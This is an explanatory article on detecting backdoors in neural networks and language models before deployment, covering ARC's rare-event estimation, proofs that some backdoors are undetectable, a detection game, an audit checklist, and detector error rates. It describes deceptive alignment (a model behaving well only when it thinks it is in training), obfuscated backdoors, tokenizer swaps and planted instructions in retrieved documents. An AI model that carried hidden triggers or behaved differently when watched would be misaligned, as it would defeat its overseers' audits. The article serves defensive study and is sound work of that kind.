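Sampling is weakest when the event is rare. If something happens on one input in 570,000, a test with 5,695 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including such an input. When it does, the estimated rate is a hundred times too high.

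ARC's researchers tested this case by estimating how often a random network's output exceeds a high threshold. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples take. It beat every alternative they tried until the events were as rare as about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times too rare for sampling.

According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals also beat naive sampling in earlier work, but importance sampling did best. Importance sampling runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely, then corrects for that choice.

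The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use such estimates in training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the plan, which is to estimate how often the model will cause catastrophe, then train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The theory behind the plan is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation of its structure, at most about as long as its weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling can in the same time. ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which might be as large and opaque as the network itself.

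The estimate depends on having a structural explanation. ARC gives the example of an algorithm that starts with a default estimate of 0, then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average output at 1. ARC's kind of algorithm would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

So far, the proven results are for networks with random weights. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that is also about random networks. The method also needs a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

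For trained networks, ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, one update at a time. If this took as long as the training itself, it would double the cost, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. ARC doesn't require the explanation to be verifiable, which makes sense for a developer studying its own model. But an outside auditor, who could check a compact proof regardless of who wrote it, would have to trust an explanation supplied by the company under audit.

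Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether a model has a backdoor. The 40-input unit from the first section has an average output of about 10⁻¹² on random inputs. An auditor would have to treat that value as alarming rather than as a rounding error, because an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it deliberately.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Wurm classified the computational complexity of detecting a backdoor. Checking robustness means determining whether some small change to one given input alters the answer. To find a trigger, an auditor would have to search through possible patterns and, for each one, prove whether it works on every input in a whole region.

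When the pattern is built from a fixed set of values, this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP in a standard ranking of difficulty. An auditor therefore can't replace the search with a manageable number of robustness checks unless that ranking collapses, which few computer scientists expect. This result concerns the worst case, and many individual networks may be easy.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found efficiently, even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for certain kinds of learning.

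### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, because judging a model from its file alone can be hopeless. The defender receives the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. A monitor that watches a model in use can do this, but an auditor with only the file has no such input to examine.

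The game is played with functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a class that both sides know. It has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a small share ε of inputs.
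4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The random trigger gives the defender a chance of detecting the backdoor. If attackers could choose the original function after seeing the trigger, they could start from a function with an odd exception at that input and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The backdoored function would look just like a normal one.

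| Class of functions | Can the defender win reliably? |
|---|---|
| Any class, with unlimited computing time | Yes, if ε is far below 1 divided by the class's VC dimension |
| Classes that a fast algorithm can learn from examples | Yes, in reasonable time, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once |
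| General logic circuits | No fast defender does noticeably better than guessing, under cryptographic assumptions |

The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that those functions can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. With unlimited time, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and checks the new function's prediction for the input in question. Most small samples miss the altered inputs, so this prediction usually matches the original function's answer. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 inputs let the defender win at least 99.8% of the time.

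The defence for decision trees doesn't involve learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep about once in a million tries. A backdoor that changes the tree's answer for very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender checks how deep the given input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input reaches a depth of 20 or more less than 0.1% of the time, so false alarms are rare.

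Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They would like a similar defence for neural networks, but an example by Thomas Read shows why that is difficult. Read starts with a formula that is true when its last two inputs are both on, then adds a backdoor that also makes it true when every input except the last is on. Written plainly, the backdoor is a part of the formula that almost never activates, like the 40-input unit. But Read found an equivalent formula in which each possible combination of inputs to each gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs to the formula. A search for parts that rarely activate would find nothing. Rewriting the formula first might expose the backdoor, but the defender would need to know how to rewrite it.

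In the negative result for circuits, the attacker wins even though the defender has the trigger. The proof relies on obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The result also applies to neural networks in general, because ReLU units can calculate "and", "or" and "not", so a large enough network can imitate any circuit.

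### Backdoors that arise through ordinary training

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that any particular backdoor is undetectable. Many of the backdoors that researchers plant by poisoning training data are easy to find, as the detection rates in the section on weight statistics show. An attacker who only contributes poisoned data can't directly scramble the finished weights, but one who supplies the finished file can. A clean result from a detector is therefore much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor when the supplier of the file might be the attacker.

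A model could also acquire hidden behaviour without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to behave differently when it doesn't. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense because its workings are so tangled. Superposition is one cause of this tangling.

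The encouraging results carry over less well to this case. The voting defence works because the trigger is random, so a freshly learned function is unlikely to share the backdoor. If the training data and architecture led to the deceptive behaviour, learning again from the same model could reproduce it. A mechanistic defence could avoid this weakness by looking for the part of the network that detects training, but nobody has one for neural networks.

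A developer worried about deceptive alignment has one advantage over the defender in the game: access to the whole training process. In the circuit construction, anyone with the secret key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training data and records might play the same role for a trained model. An auditor who receives only the final weights has neither the key nor the records.

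## Putting the checks together before deployment

Someone who has downloaded a model still has to accept or reject it, even though no check can rule out every backdoor. The best order is to confirm that the file is the one that will be deployed, then confirm which base model it came from, then compare the two, because each check is useful only if the one before it succeeded.

| Step | Findings that stop the process | Findings that only direct the next steps |
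|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the file and architecture | The signature doesn't match, or the file contains unexplained code | There is no signature |
| 2. Confirm the base | The model is unrelated to the base its supplier named | The supplier named no base |
| 3. Compare with the base | Weights differ that the supplier said were unchanged | A few rows changed far more than the rest |
| 4. Check layer spectra | None | A layer looks untrained or unlike the others |
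| 5. Screen with matched detectors | None | A detector flags the model |
| 6. Read suspicious components | None | The weights suggest a trigger or a planted output |
| 7. Run the model on those leads | Harmful behaviour appears with the suspected trigger and not without it | The results are ambiguous |

A model fails one of the first three steps if a claim by its supplier turns out to be false, and it fails the last step if someone makes it misbehave. Steps 4 to 6 can only raise suspicion, because harmless models often look odd too.

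### Fixing the file and its base

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes it. The developer publishes a signed hash, and the auditor recalculates the hash from the download to check that they match. In the format NVIDIA uses, one signature covers the hashes of all the files in the package, including the tokenizer, which converts between text and token numbers. If someone swapped the tokenizer's entries for "approve" and "reject", the program would print "reject" wherever the model's output was the token for "approve", even though no weight had changed.

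Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking where a model file came from before testing it, because testing shows how the file behaves but not what it is. Scovetta (2026) announced their joint guidance in October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and Markovic (2026) quotes their advice to "establish provenance before behavior" in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If a model has no signature, the companies advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

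A matching hash doesn't show that a model is harmless. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file proves nothing about the model's behaviour. The auditor should get the hash from the developer through a separate channel.

Opening the file can also be dangerous because pickle, PyTorch's default model format, can run code as it loads. An auditor who never runs the model might still run an attacker's program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists alternatives such as safetensors, and notes that a signed upload guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

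The auditor should examine the exact version that will be deployed, because an audit of the original model doesn't cover a compressed copy. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, compressing or merging a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on tasks.

The lineage tests of Zhu and colleagues can then check the supplier's claim about the base model. If the basic test finds no relation, either the claim is false or someone has shuffled the hidden units, and the supplier should say which.

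### From the weight difference to a lead

After subtracting the base model's weights, the auditor should look at where the weights changed as well as how much. Zeng, Severi and colleagues recommend this comparison to model hubs in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). Fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas planting a backdoor by editing a few hidden units makes large changes to a few rows or columns.

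Suppose 1,000 rows in one model each moved a distance of 1, and a single row in another model moved 31.6. The overall size of the weight difference (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 31.6 for both. But the largest change to a row is 1 in the first model and 31.6 in the second, so ranking the rows by how far they moved distinguishes the two models.

Training on poisoned data may spread a backdoor over many rows, in which case WeightWatch's list of the strongest directions is better suited to finding it. Layer spectra add only a list of layers to inspect more closely.

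The choice of detector depends on the kind of model. Final-layer statistics suit image classifiers with ReLUs, and the method in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) checks LoRA adapters using only their weights. Large language models are harder to check. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models.

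AI agents working with Zeng and colleagues built a detector that identifies directly edited language models without a reference model. It caught 91.4% of the edited test models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. Backdoors that a model learned in training may leave different traces, so an auditor can't assume the same rates for them.

The next step is to form a testable claim about the suspicious component. Matrix products can suggest which tokens are involved, and a language model with a Python session can do much of this work. A language model's verdict alone is less useful. In the Turing Institute's tests, Astra often identified the poisoned model but never found its trigger.

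### Running the model on what the weights point to

Running a model rarely exposes a backdoor unless you already have some idea what to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers collected 512 unprompted texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it.

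An approximate lead can be enough, because partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that takes advantage of this:

1. Prompt the model to repeat text it has memorised, which tends to include fragments of the poisoned training data.
2. Pick out suspicious strings from that text.
3. Run the model on each string and check whether its attention fixes on the string regardless of the rest of the prompt, and whether its output becomes much less varied.
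4. Rank the strings as possible triggers.

An auditor could apply the third step to strings suggested by the weights. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and found that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner needs the weight file but also runs the model, so it isn't strictly data-free.

The auditor should test each suspected trigger on an isolated machine, using the same prompts with and without it. If harmful behaviour appears reliably only with the trigger, rejecting the model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that none of it remains.

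The result doesn't prove that someone planted the behaviour. Ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. The distinction matters when accusing a supplier, but a harmful weakness is a reason not to deploy the model, whatever its cause.

### What a flag is worth

How likely a flagged model is to be backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a platform has 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and its detector catches 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones. Weight Oracles reported these rates at one threshold.

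| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 1,980 | 2,074 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 7,920 | 7,926 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 flags, about 4.5%, are correct. If the platform deleted every flagged model, it would delete about 21 harmless models for each backdoored one. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 94 of the 9,900 clean models, a false positive rate of about 0.95%. At the rates Zeng and colleagues measured, about 91 flags would be correct and 960 would be false, so 8.7% would be correct.

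Not being flagged is more informative here. An unflagged model has a 6 in 7,926 chance of having a backdoor, or about 1 in 1,300, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. But if attackers adapted until the detector caught only 20% of their models, the same share as it flags among clean ones, the chance that an unflagged model has a backdoor would return to 1 in 100.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If the errors of the two detectors above were independent, both would flag about 86 backdoored models and 192 clean ones, so 31% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. If the first detector also flagged every clean model that the second one did, all 960 of the second detector's false flags would remain.

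It takes many clean models to show that a false positive rate is low. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models and none of 17 clean ones "backdoored". With no false alarms in 17 models, the true rate could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.95% would take about 315 clean models without a false alarm. The scanner labelled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean ones "suspicious", so that label was useless for clearing models.

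### Controls

Anyone judging another party's audit should ask which controls it included. A control is a test case for which the auditor knows the correct result.

Shuffling the numbers within each matrix exposes readers that rely on the prompt, on memory or on statistics that ignore position, because their answers don't change after the shuffle. In Goworek and colleagues' game experiments, Qwen3.8-27B named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts (38%) with the real weights and 17 of 116 (15%) with shuffled ones. It was getting some information from the weights, but was still wrong most of the time.

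Auditing untrained networks with the same architecture exposes false findings produced by the method. Because these networks have had no training, any "learned" circuit found in them must come from the architecture, the random starting weights or the method itself.

A rule against models that differ too much from their base could reject a harmless fine-tune and pass a poisoned one. Tanveer compared two copies of GPT-2 whose fine-tuning differed only in the random seed, and their predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.057. A backdoored version of another model, Phi-2, had a KL divergence of 0.000015 from the original on eight ordinary prompts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models differ.

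Testing a detector on models from another source shows whether it has learned to rely on details of how one laboratory trains its models. Many TrojAI detectors did much worse on models from a different round, even though the same organisers made the models for both rounds.

The rules for an audit should set the threshold, the number of attempts and what counts as success in advance, so that the auditor can't choose whichever test gives an interesting answer. If an auditor tries 20 independent statistics, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags a clean model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

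They should also set which tools the reader may use, and the auditor should enforce those limits. When Goworek and colleagues had language models translate a network into a program, they told the models not to run the network but did not block them from running it. Another agent later confirmed that the models had not run it.

An audit can pass all these controls and still be unable to find a backdoor in the model being audited. The auditor should therefore also try the audit on copies of that model with backdoors planted in them.

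### Risks outside the weights

The weights determine a network's output only if the software runs the network as intended. Suppose altered inference code drops the hidden biases from the hand-computed network in the first section. For the input (1, 0), both hidden units then give 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1 instead of 1. The weight file is the same, so examining it would not reveal the change. Hardware can matter too. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports that identical weights behaved harmlessly on one kind of chip and harmfully on another, and advises auditing a model where it will run.

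The input also includes text that the user never sees. An operator can use a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, to tell an honest model to promote a product. Retrieved documents can contain an attacker's instructions, which the model may follow.

The tools a model can use determine how much damage a bad output can do. Tanveer notes that a model's request to use a tool is only text until the surrounding software accepts and executes it. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to keep credentials and sensitive files where the model can't access them, log its actions, and require approval for consequential ones. If a company provides a model only through an online service, an audit of a downloaded file doesn't show that the service runs the same file.

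### Present practice

Hugging Face mainly checks files for malicious code. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, it scans every file each time someone updates a repository. It also lists the outside code that pickle files call, a check it calls "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a JFrog tool that analyses code inside model files, and Hugging Face also uses Protect AI's Guardian, which looks for known file exploits. A backdoor in the weights needs no code, so a backdoored model can pass all these checks.

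Microsoft analyses the layers and tensors of the most prominent models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue for tampering or corruption, and marks scanned models on their model cards. It publishes no error rates in its description of the scans and acknowledges that no scan catches everything. It uses the term "backdoor detection" for finding things like code execution and network calls, which is different from finding a trigger that a model learned in training.

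NVIDIA signs its models and lists a "model code and weight audit" among its security measures. The phrase alone doesn't show that the audit looks for learned backdoors.

Security companies are developing ways to check model weights directly. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* reported that frontier agents can identify anomalous weight edits. The same month, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* presented a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. These are research results and don't show that any hub screens its uploads this way. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hubs do so, and that they display each model's origin and audit status before download.

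The US research agency IARPA tested weight analysis for years in its TrojAI programme. The recommendations in the summary of the programme's final report are more general and don't mention weight analysis by name. They include having a red team or certification body test models before critical use, as well as provenance checks, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring. Outside evaluators with only black-box access couldn't use weight analysis.

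### Wording an audit's conclusion

A useful audit conclusion identifies the file, the tests and their measured error rates. Weight checks are not enough to call a language model "safe" or "free of backdoors", but saying only that no audit can guarantee safety doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy the model, because that is true of every model.

With invented figures, the conclusion for a model that failed might read:

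> The model produced commands to delete files in response to 97 of 100 prompts containing the suspected trigger, and to none of the same prompts without it. The auditors recommend rejecting the model. They did not establish who introduced this behaviour or whether it was deliberate.

For a model that passed, it might read:

> The auditors examined the package with the hash listed above, and its signature matches the developer's. Using a lineage test, they found that the model is related to the base model the developer named (p < 0.001). They compared every weight matrix with the base and applied one detector, using a threshold they had set before opening the file. At this threshold, the detector had caught 94 of 100 backdoored test models from another laboratory and wrongly flagged 3 of 400 clean ones. None of the test models was designed to evade it. The detector did not flag this model.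 Three hidden units had changed unusually strongly, so the auditors ran the model on 600 prompts chosen to activate them, and saw no harmful behaviour. These results make a backdoor of the kinds tested less likely, but do not rule out other kinds or a backdoor designed to evade these checks. They apply only to this package on the hardware tested, and do not cover system prompts, tools, retrieved documents or changes to the inference code.
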